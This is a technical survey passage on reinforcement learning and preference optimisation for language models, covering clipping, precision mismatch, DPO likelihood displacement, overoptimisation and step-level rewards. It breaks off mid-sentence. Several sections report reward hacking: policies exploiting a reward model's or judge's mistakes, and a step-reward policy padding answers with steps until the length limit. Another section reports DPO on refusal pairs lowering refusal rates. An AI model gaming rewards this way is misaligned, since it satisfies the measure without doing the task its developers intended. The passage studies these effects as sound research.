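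PPO's clipping makes entropy collapse worse. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1. DAPO raises the upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower bound unchanged. With this change, entropy stayed higher and accuracy rose from 36 to 38 per cent. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, under certain conditions, that the upper clip lowers entropy even if the rewards are random. Some of the collapse therefore comes from the algorithm rather than from what the policy has learned about the task, so there is good reason to expect it with learned rewards too.

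The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a simple entropy bonus works poorly for reasoning models. Cui and colleagues instead restrict only the tokens with the highest covariance, either by blocking some of their gradients or by adding a KL penalty. verl's *Recipe*, a guide to using these methods, reports average improvements over GRPO of 2.0 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model. The survey also describes ProRL, which combines DAPO's clipping with a KL penalty and periodically replaces the reference model. ProRL has trained policies for thousands of steps.

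RLHF normally includes a KL penalty from the start, which should slow the collapse in variety. However, a stronger penalty didn't preserve variety in Kirk and colleagues' experiments.

### Stale rollouts

The importance ratio is supposed to correct for rollouts from an older policy. It comes from an identity that holds for any function $f$ and any two distributions $p$ and $q$, provided $q$ can produce everything that $p$ can:

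$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,f(y)\right]$$

The identity holds for an average over many samples. Zheng and colleagues object that GRPO applies a separate ratio to the single token sampled at each position, so the ratios mostly add noise. They also argue that, because the reward is given for the whole answer, the correction should apply to the whole answer.

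The exact ratio for an answer is the product of its token ratios, and this can be enormous. If each of 300 tokens has become 1 per cent more probable, the product is about 20. The method that Zheng and colleagues propose, GSPO, uses the geometric mean instead:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

In this example $s_i$ is 1.01. GSPO clips whole answers and has much tighter limits, 0.9997 and 1.0004, so it would clip this answer if the answer had a positive advantage. In the GSPO paper's experiments, GSPO clipped about a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO did, yet it learned faster and its training stayed stable.

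The benefit was greatest for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. In one such model with 30 billion parameters, about 10 per cent of the experts used for the same answer changed after a single update. This made token probabilities fluctuate, so GRPO worked only if the program recorded the old choice of experts and reused it, a step GSPO did not need.

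GSPO's success is better established than the reason for it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared a close variant of GSPO with a version that kept the clipping but did not weight answers by the ratio. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the two learning curves mostly overlapped. In that test, excluding answers that had become too different mattered, while reweighting the rest made little difference.

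Large training runs also use stale rollouts deliberately, because waiting for every answer to finish leaves processors idle. In the system that Khatri and colleagues chose, some processors generate answers continuously while others update the policy. The generating processors receive new parameters immediately, even in the middle of an answer. Updates pause if they get too far ahead, and a limit of eight steps worked best. The system reached a similar final accuracy to the usual batch method with much less computation.

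Khatri and colleagues combined it with CISPO, a loss that caps the importance ratio but still lets every token contribute a gradient. They used the full recipe, ScaleRL, to train an 8-billion-parameter model stably for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Moderate staleness is therefore manageable on mathematics problems. The same corrections should work in RLHF, since the ratio depends on the policy's probabilities and not on the reward. But RLHF with a reward model has a further problem, which is that the model's scores become less reliable as the policy changes.

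### When two programs disagree about the same model

A rollout can be off-policy even when it was sampled with the latest parameters, because developers usually sample answers with one program, built for speed, and calculate gradients with another. Even with the same parameters, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because they do the arithmetic in different orders and round differently.

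In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace most of the mismatch between the training and sampling programs to BF16, the standard number format for training. BF16 and the older FP16 both use 16 bits per number. BF16 covers a far wider range, but the next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078, compared with 1.00098 for FP16. The resulting rounding errors build up over an answer. If the training program gave every token a probability just 0.1 per cent lower than the sampling program did, a 300-token answer would be 26 per cent less probable, and a 12,000-token answer about 160,000 times less probable. Real errors partly cancel, but longer answers still had larger mismatches in BF16. With FP16, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller.

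To test whether this affected training, they selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. A sound algorithm should eventually train the model to solve nearly all of them.

| Number format and method | Peak training accuracy | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BF16, GRPO | 73% or 84% | Collapsed |
| BF16, with a correction for each token | 82% or 88% | Collapsed |
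| BF16, with a correction for each whole answer | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16 | 99% | Stable |

The pairs of figures are for two different software frameworks. Switching to FP16 took a few lines of code and almost eliminated the differences between the algorithms. It also improved stability or learning speed for larger models, a mixture-of-experts model and LoRA adapters. Tiny gradients can round to zero in FP16 because its range is narrow. Programs avoid this by multiplying the loss by a large number and then dividing the gradients by the same number.

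Even with the corrections, training improves the policy as the training program computes it, but users get answers from the sampling program. FP16 largely removes this problem. When Qi and colleagues tested a model without training it, both formats gave similar accuracy, so the improvement from FP16 came from better training rather than more precise answers.

Later work disputes that precision is the whole cause. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) says that differences in low-level code and in how programs divide work among processors contribute just as much. *Beyond Precision* (2026) says that the mismatch grows during training along with gradient noise. Its remedy, adjusting the learning rate when answers suddenly get longer (an early sign of trouble), kept training stable and reduced the mismatch. The two accounts are compatible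 if rounding starts the mismatch and noisy updates enlarge it. Qi and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow before every collapse.

The effect of numerical precision depends on the rest of the training recipe. When Khatri and colleagues used 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer, the fitted ceiling on accuracy rose from 52 to 61 per cent with their early recipe. With the full recipe, the change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model.

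Rounding errors don't depend on where the reward comes from, so RLHF has them too. They probably do less harm there, because a typical chat answer is much shorter than a reasoning model's solution and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. None of these experiments tested whether the harm is smaller in RLHF.

### How much bias can a pretrained model tolerate?

It is surprising that such small errors matter, because earlier reinforcement learning systems, such as those that learned Atari games from scratch, reused old experience freely and didn't need their programs to produce identical numbers.

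One speculative explanation is that the updates become unstable because of bias, which is error that pushes every update in the same wrong direction. Pretraining has already tuned a language model so finely that almost any such push makes it worse. A system that learns from scratch still improves when its updates point in a slightly wrong direction. Its main problem is variance, which is random error that averages out, because it gets so little information.

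The BF16 results partly fit this account. Methods with more bias and less variance learned quickly and then collapsed, while the method that corrected whole answers had less bias and stayed stable but learned slowly. FP16 is weaker evidence because it reduced both bias and variance.

Other results show that pretrained models tolerate considerable bias. ScaleRL ran stably for 100,000 GPU-hours even though it uses rollouts up to eight steps old and introduces bias by capping the ratios that would correct for them. GSPO's geometric mean is also an inexact correction, and removing it as a weight made almost no difference. The harmful biases may be those that grow during training, as the mismatch did before each collapse, while clipping and caps limit the others.

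The contrast with Atari also has a simpler possible explanation. A game-playing system chooses among a few joystick moves, whereas a language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens, thousands of times per answer, and small errors in the token probabilities multiply. That would make training on long answers unstable however much pretraining the model had. All the language models in these experiments had extensive pretraining. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add the same bias to models with different amounts of pretraining and keep answer length fixed.

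## Why direct preference optimisation can lower the probability of good answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids many of the instabilities of reinforcement learning by training the policy directly on preference pairs. But preferred answers often become less likely during training, even as the loss falls.

### From the best policy to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta} / Z$. RLHF goes from a reward to a policy. DPO goes the other way, by taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

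$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is impractical. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels. With the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, what remains of each reward is $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, called the implicit reward. The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with implicit rewards in place of scores. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, whose implicit rewards are $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$, it is

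$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

The implicit reward is positive for answers that are more likely under the trained model than under the reference model, and negative for those that are less likely. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model. Comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, and in this form the constant is the one that makes $Z(x)$ equal to 1.

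The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

Each update pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. A weight scales both pushes. As in reward model training, this weight is the probability the model assigns to the rejected answer being the better one. It starts at one half for every pair because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model. When the researchers left the weight out, the model could degenerate.

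DPO needs no reward model, value model or sampling during training. It did at least as well as RLHF with PPO in tests on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

In exchange, DPO gives up feedback on what the policy currently produces. If an RLHF policy starts to answer the moon-landing prompt with empty praise, the reward model will score some of those answers, correctly or not. A DPO policy could start doing the same without any effect on the loss if no pair in the dataset contains such an answer.

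### Only the difference counts

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred moon-landing answer a probability of 10 per cent and the rejected one 8 per cent. Real answers have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same. The table shows two policies that training might produce, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Reference model | First policy | Second policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred answer | 10% | 5% | 40% |
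| Rejected answer | 8% | 1% | 8% |
| All other answers | 82% | 94% | 52% |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.626 | 0.626 |

The first policy halves the probability of the preferred answer but cuts the probability of the rejected answer to an eighth, so the ratio between them becomes four times as large. The second reaches the same ratio by making the preferred answer four times as likely. Both policies have the same preference loss, although a user would be far better off with the second. The next-token loss on the preferred answer would distinguish them, because it would rise from 2.3 to 3.0 under the first policy and fall under the second.

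A reward model's loss also depends only on the difference between two scores, but all of its scores for a prompt can fall by the same amount without consequence. A language model's probabilities must sum to one, so if both answers in a pair become less likely, other answers must become more likely, and the pair contains no information about which ones should.

### When "No" turns into "Yes"

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this effect likelihood displacement. They say it occurs when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers. It is benign if the answers that become more probable are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

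DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer even when a model is trained on a single prompt and both answers are single words. In one experiment, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, averaged over ten runs with one prompt each, while versions of "Yes" became more likely. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", lost nearly all of its probability for "Yes", but most of that went to variants such as lower-case "yes", which is harmless.

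A language model stores a vector for each token, and a token's logit is the inner product of its vector with the current hidden state. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes most of their shared meaning, and the remaining direction may align only weakly with the preferred token's vector.

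Suppose the token vectors have two components, one for negation and one for emphasis. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (−0.2, −1), which points slightly away from negation. The table shows the result after training has moved the hidden state by five times this difference, with the token vectors held fixed.

| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
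| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | −1.0 | 85% | 45% |
| Never | −6.2 | 1% | under 0.01% |
| Yes | +1.0 | 14% | 55% |

"No" has gained enormously on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" is now the likeliest answer.

The same thing happened on a more important task, refusing unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT write two answers to each request, then trained them with DPO to prefer refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma, and the rates dropped similarly on held-out prompts. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70 per cent of pairs both answers were refusals, and a reward model had picked the better one. Training on these pairs made refusals less likely overall. Each model was trained on its own answers, so on-policy data alone doesn't prevent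 displacement.

### Which similar pairs do harm

For longer answers, the relevant similarity is between the hidden states the model produces while reading them. Writing $h^+_k$ and $h^-_k$ for the hidden states from which the model predicts token $k$ of the preferred and rejected answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score for each pair:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\ \sum_k h^-_k \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^+_k \Big\|^2$$

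A higher score predicts more displacement. To test this, models were trained on sets of 512 pairs with different scores from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The log-probability of the preferred answers fell more in sets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits needed to turn one answer in a pair into the other didn't predict displacement.

Words shared by both answers can still lower the probability of the good answer when the two are nearly identical. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the correct label became more likely. When both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement", the probability of the whole correct answer fell, and it fell further than with the shorter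 ending "sentiment".

The tokens after the point where the two answers differ cause the fall. Suppose the preferred answer is "People flew a rocket to the moon" and the rejected one is "People flew an airship to the moon". The model gives "moon" a probability of 0.9 in the rocket sentence and 0.6 in the airship sentence. By the formula for logit changes, the preferred answer raises the logit of "moon" by 0.1 and the rejected answer lowers it by 0.4 (in units of the step size). The two contexts are similar and the model uses many of the same parameters for both, so the net effect is to make "moon" less likely in both.

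Yuan and colleagues also prove that the probability of the preferred answer rises when both answers are single tokens. This doesn't contradict the "No" and "Never" result, because their proof assumes that the hidden states are fixed and that the model spreads its probability evenly over a set of candidate tokens. Razin and colleagues let the hidden states change, as ordinary training does, so the probabilities of tokens with similar vectors move together.

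### Entangled gradients

Both effects are cases of a more general condition. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Yuan and colleagues show that one small DPO update changes the log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\left(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

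where $C$ is positive. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ measures how far a change that raises one answer also raises the other. Yuan and colleagues call the resulting dependence gradient entanglement. The gap between the two answers always widens or stays the same, but either answer can move in the wrong direction.

| $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ | Change in preferred | Change in rejected |
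| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | +3 | −8 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

The second row shows the usual failure, since the rejected answer often has the larger gradient. In the third row, the rejected answer becomes more likely, which is a problem if training was meant to stop the model from writing it.

### Squeezing

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found that every answer they tracked became less likely during DPO, including rewordings of the preferred and rejected answers.

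The explanation starts from the logit formula, which implies that pushing down one token raises the most likely of the other tokens the most. The effect depends on how likely the rejected token was before the update. The table compares a large negative update (step size 1) on an unlikely token with the same update on a likely one.

| Token | Before, rejected token unlikely | After | Before, rejected token likely | After |
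| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% | 60% | 44% |
| Model's favourite of the rest | 90% | 96% | 30% | 44% |
| Another alternative | 9% | 4% | 10% | 12% |

When the rejected token was already unlikely, it had almost no probability to lose, so most of the probability the favourite gained came from the other alternative. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. In DPO, the push towards the preferred answer can counteract it. If both answers are single tokens and their logits can move independently, the side effects of the two pushes cancel exactly. After the answers diverge, though, the model predicts their tokens from different contexts, and the cancellation is no longer exact.

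Off-policy pairs are particularly prone to this, because people or other models wrote the answers and the policy may give both a low probability. The squeezed probability then goes to whatever output was already most likely, which may be neither answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after DPO. The weight in the DPO gradient should weaken the push on rejected answers that the policy has already separated from the preferred ones, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, argues that it often doesn't weaken the push enough.

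### Overoptimisation without a reward model

A falling probability doesn't always mean that the policy is getting worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that developers usually train the reference model on the preferred answers first. If it has learned their distribution well, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right] \approx -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

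The right side starts at zero and can't be positive, so any change to the policy must make the preferred answers less likely on average.

They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human ones. As the preferred answers became less likely, win rates first rose and then fell. Win rates followed the same pattern as the KL divergence from the reference model increased. With weak KL constraints, the policies were often best a quarter of the way through one pass over the data. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, although a simple quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well.

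Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. The 1-billion-parameter model's win rate began to fall almost immediately, while larger models held up better. For DPO, the win rate had little relation to the loss or to how accurately the implicit reward picked the preferred answer, so developers can't use either measure to decide when to stop training. The win rate still rose and then fell even with a correction for length, a known weakness of DPO.

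The researchers attribute this to the loss, which leaves too much undetermined. Suppose one labeller prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared answer C with either. If the reference model gave A and B equal probability, the loss is at its minimum whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. The loss is therefore the same whether the policy gives A and B 50 per cent each, or gives them 0.1 per cent each and C 99.8 per cent. In RLHF, a reward model might also overrate C, but the developers could sample C from the policy and ask people to judge it.

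### Coverage and fresh pairs

How much a set of pairs can teach depends on whether it contains the kinds of answer the ideal policy would give. Researchers call this coverage. The earlier definition by Foster and colleagues compares the probabilities of whole answers. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, compare how much the answers' features vary. If $V(\pi)$ is the covariance of the features under policy $\pi$, coverage is the smallest $C$ for which

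$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C\, V(\pi)$$

which means that no combination of features has more than $C$ times as much variance under the ideal policy as under the policy that wrote the pairs. Despite the name, a large $C$ means poor coverage.

Suppose the ideal policy uses an everyday comparison, such as "as far as driving around the world ten times", in half of its moon-landing answers, and the reference model does so in 1 per cent. A pair shows whether labellers like such comparisons only if exactly one of its answers has one, which is true of 2 per cent of pairs. For this feature, $C$ is 0.25 / 0.0099, or about 25. If a first round of training raises the policy's rate to 20 per cent, 32 per cent of new pairs will differ in this feature, and $C$ will fall to 1.6. Each round therefore makes the next round's labels more useful.

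Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method limited to pairs from the reference model needs a number of comparisons proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$ to learn the ideal policy's parameters to within an error of $\varepsilon$. Iterated DPO, which samples and labels new pairs from the current policy each round, needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C \log(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ is the maximum distance between the ideal parameters and the reference model's. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, methods limited to the reference model's pairs need 100,000 comparisons and iterated DPO needs about 3,700, ignoring constants and the number of features.

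Even with fresh pairs, the first batch must still be about as large as $C$, because it comes from the reference model. The proof also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and that the family of policies is simple and contains the ideal one.

Kim and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with either five rounds of iterated DPO, which uses fresh pairs each round, or five passes over the first round's pairs. The model kept improving with iterated DPO, but the fixed pairs stopped helping after the first pass. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for length. Three passes over fixed pairs raised the win rate from 32.0 to 41.3 per cent, while three rounds of fresh pairs raised it to 45.4 per cent.

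Reward models labelled the pairs in both experiments. Iterated DPO brings back the sampling that DPO had removed. Unless people label every round, it also brings back a reward model or some other automatic judge, and the policy can then learn that judge's mistakes, as in RLHF.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to add the next-token loss on the preferred answer, with a weight of $\lambda$:

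$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

This strengthens the push on the preferred answer relative to the push on the rejected one. In the second row of the gradient table, making the upward push 1.5 times as strong changes the preferred answer by 1.5 × 4 − 5 = +1 and the rejected one by 1.5 × 5 − 9 = −1.5, so both now move in the right direction. Making it twice as strong gives +3 and +1, so the rejected answer becomes more likely too. Yuan and colleagues show that using the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, here 3 to 2, never makes the preferred answer less likely or the rejected one more likely if the update is small enough. A fixed $\lambda$ can't match that ratio for every pair. In their experiments on Reddit summaries, four existing methods with an added likelihood term consistently raised the probability of the preferred answers. Whether that is desirable depends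 on the data, since the preferred answer may only be the better of two bad ones.

Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and DPO then raised the refusal rate. Adding a likelihood term also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85 per cent of the labels wastes a lot of work if people supplied them. Filtering may also be unnecessary for general instruction following, where DPO has often worked well and displacement may be mostly harmless.

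Changing the shape of the loss helps with overoptimisation. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers grows, whereas IPO, a variant of DPO, uses a squared loss that is smallest at a fixed gap and rises beyond it. In the experiments on Reddit summaries, Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO with the same $\beta$, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation. But IPO still constrains only the gap, and Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with it as well. SPPO sets separate targets for the preferred and rejected answers, and in Yuan and colleagues' experiments the probability of the preferred answers rose while that of the rejected answers fell.

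Of these remedies, only iterated DPO lets developers see which answers have gained probability. If training on pairs of refusals makes a model more likely to help with harmful requests, its next batch of answers will include some of that help, and a judge can mark it as rejected. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment used a single batch, so it doesn't test this. The two answers in each new pair may become more alike as the policy improves, which would make displacement worse, so selecting pairs in every round could be worthwhile.

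Developers also have to choose a reference model for each round. Using the previous round's policy seems natural, but Kim and colleagues show that the effect of the reward then accumulates. After $K$ ideal rounds the policy is

$$\pi_K \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{K r/\beta}$$

which is the same as dividing $\beta$ by $K$. In the earlier example of the gushing answers that a reward model overrated, one round with $\beta = 1$ leaves them at 0.2 per cent of the total. Five such rounds are equivalent to $\beta = 0.2$, at which they make up 95 per cent. Kim and colleagues tested this with REBEL, a related method that fits differences in a reward model's scores and moves its reference every round. Its win rate peaked at 43.8 per cent in the third round and slipped to 42.9 by the fifth, while a version that corrected for the accumulation was still improving. The drop is small, and Ackermann and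 colleagues got better summaries by moving the reference, so a few moves may do no harm. Keeping the original reference model avoids the accumulation altogether.

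## Getting more information from each judgement

A labeller's choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. To learn more from each judgement, developers can choose more informative pairs, score parts of an answer, collect criticism in words, or have a teacher model score every token. More detailed feedback should speed up learning, but it doesn't necessarily make training more stable, because a detailed judgement can be wrong in more places.

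### Choosing which answers to compare

If two answers about the moon landing differ only in whether they say "rocket" or "spaceship", labellers may split evenly between them. Each choice then carries a full bit of information, but the reward model learns almost nothing useful from it. A better pair is one where labellers have a preference that the reward model hasn't yet learned.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) finds such pairs with a reward model that has 100 small scoring networks, called heads, on top of one shared language model. The heads are trained on the same choices but start from different random weights, so their predictions tend to differ where the choices leave the score uncertain. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the rater compares the pair on which the heads' predictions vary most.

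Suppose every head gives the first answer in one pair a 50 per cent chance of winning. For another pair, half of the heads say 90 per cent and half say 10. Both choices look like coin flips on average, but the information a choice gives about which heads are right is

$$I = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each head's prediction})$$

This is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the first pair and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the second. The program uses a simpler measure, the variance of the predictions, which is 0 for the first pair and 0.16 for the second.

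In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

The experiments started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after supervised fine-tuning. The baseline, offline RLHF, collected all its comparisons of that model's responses before training the policy. The new method updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier methods for choosing comparisons reduced the number needed by a factor of two to five.

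Part of this tenfold saving comes from using fresh answers, since a version that updated continuously but picked its pairs at random also beat the baseline. The paper projects a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but this depends on extending the baseline's curve to a billion choices, 5,000 times as many as in the experiment.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, made these choices in place of human labellers, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The same model then judged the final policies, so a policy that exploited its mistakes would have counted as an improvement. Real labellers may also find it harder to judge the pairs that a reward model is uncertain about. The heads of the ensemble may all share a mistake, in which case they would not disagree in a way that leads the program to request labels that could correct it.

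Continuous updating introduced another instability. In earlier online methods, the win rate rose and then fell sharply. The policy update weights each answer by its predicted chance of beating its rival, minus one half. If one answer has a 70 per cent chance of winning, its weight is +0.2 and its rival's is −0.2. Asghari and colleagues stopped the fall by adding a small positive number to every weight. Adding 0.05, for example, would change these weights to +0.25 and −0.15. Adding a likelihood term to DPO also strengthens the part of the update that raises the preferred answer's probability, so the two changes may work for the same reason.

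### Scoring parts of an answer

A labeller could mark "culminated in a successful lunar landing" as too difficult for a six-year-old and leave the rest of the Apollo answer unmarked. Training can use this span-level reward to lower the probability of just those words. The policy learns where the fault is, but not what to write instead. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly object that turning written criticism into span scores reduces it to numbers again.

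A rubric splits the judgement by criterion instead of by position. For the moon-landing prompt, the criteria might be that the answer uses familiar words, mentions the rocket, says that the astronauts came home, stays under 100 words and avoids false statements. Five yes-or-no verdicts can carry up to 5 bits. If the training program adds them up, only six totals are possible, so the policy gets at most 2.6 bits, and the total doesn't show which criteria the answer failed. The rubric also doesn't measure qualities that its writer left out. An answer could meet all five criteria and still be patronising, and training on the total wouldn't discourage that.

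Step-level rewards, also called process rewards, score each step of a solution. Mark Gernitis tested them in a 2026 student project at Stanford, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* He trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO and changed only the reward. One version checked the final answer, and another used Math-Shepherd, an open reward model, to estimate after each line whether the solution was on the right track.

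Rewards based on checking only the final answer raised accuracy from 37.5 to about 52 per cent. With step-level rewards, accuracy peaked at about 48 per cent and then collapsed to zero in every configuration. The policy learned to write more and more steps until it reached the length limit without giving an answer.

The step-level version credited each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, after adjusting the scores to average zero within each group. If every score is 0.5 above average, a step's advantage is 2 when four scores are summed and 10 when twenty are. The spread of the advantages peaked at 9.05, compared with 0.64 for the final-answer reward. The peak came at training step 28 on average, while answers were still short. Answers reached the length limit at around training step 70, and accuracy collapsed soon afterwards. Gernitis concludes that the oversized updates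 set off the collapse and drove the policy towards longer answers.

A different step-level reward could remove the incentive to add steps. If $V_k$ is the estimated chance of success after step $k$, the program could reward the change in that estimate. Over $K$ steps the rewards then add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (V_k - V_{k-1}) = V_K - V_0$$

so twenty steps earn no more than four unless they end in a better position. Gernitis didn't test this version. It would still depend on the accuracy of the estimates, which came from a model that never saw the correct answer. The project covers one small model and one way of dividing a solution into steps, and each test used only 100 problems. It therefore shows how a step-level reward can fail, not that such rewards usually do.

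### Criticism in words

A labeller could write, "A six-year-old won't know what a program is. Say that people flew there in a rocket." This identifies the fault and suggests a fix. Given this comment, the model can probably write a better answer, but a user wants a good answer the first time.

Song and colleagues have a model answer a prompt, read criticism of its answer and write a second attempt. They then train the model to make the second attempt more likely given the original prompt alone, so that it learns to do without the criticism. A second method trains the model to predict the criticism.

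The first method needs an unusual baseline. Suppose two of eight first attempts succeed, and all eight succeed after criticism. GRPO would compare the second attempts with each other and give each an advantage of zero. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts, 0.25, so each second attempt gets an advantage of 0.75. This update disappears only when all the first attempts succeed too, so the model no longer needs the criticism.

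The trained model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the criticism. The table shows results for first attempts, with writing scored out of 10.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Matching second attempts | Predicting criticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knights and Knaves logic puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
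| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The first method did worse when the researchers replaced the criticism with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the criticism mattered. But the critic was almost 30 times as large as the learner, so some of the gain may come from the critic's greater knowledge, which GRPO's reward doesn't pass on. The writing tests are the closest to RLHF, though language models supplied both the criticism and the scores.

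The second attempts are off-policy, because the model wrote them after reading something it won't see later. Song and colleagues tried to correct for this with importance ratios, but training was unstable even with clipping. Leaving the correction out made the updates biased but worked better. Random error did more damage than bias in this case, which is evidence against the idea that pretrained models can tolerate very little bias.

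### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation combines feedback as dense as pretraining's with text that the student model writes itself. A teacher model reads the student's answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. In the version that Thinking Machines uses, the advantage of token $y_t$ is

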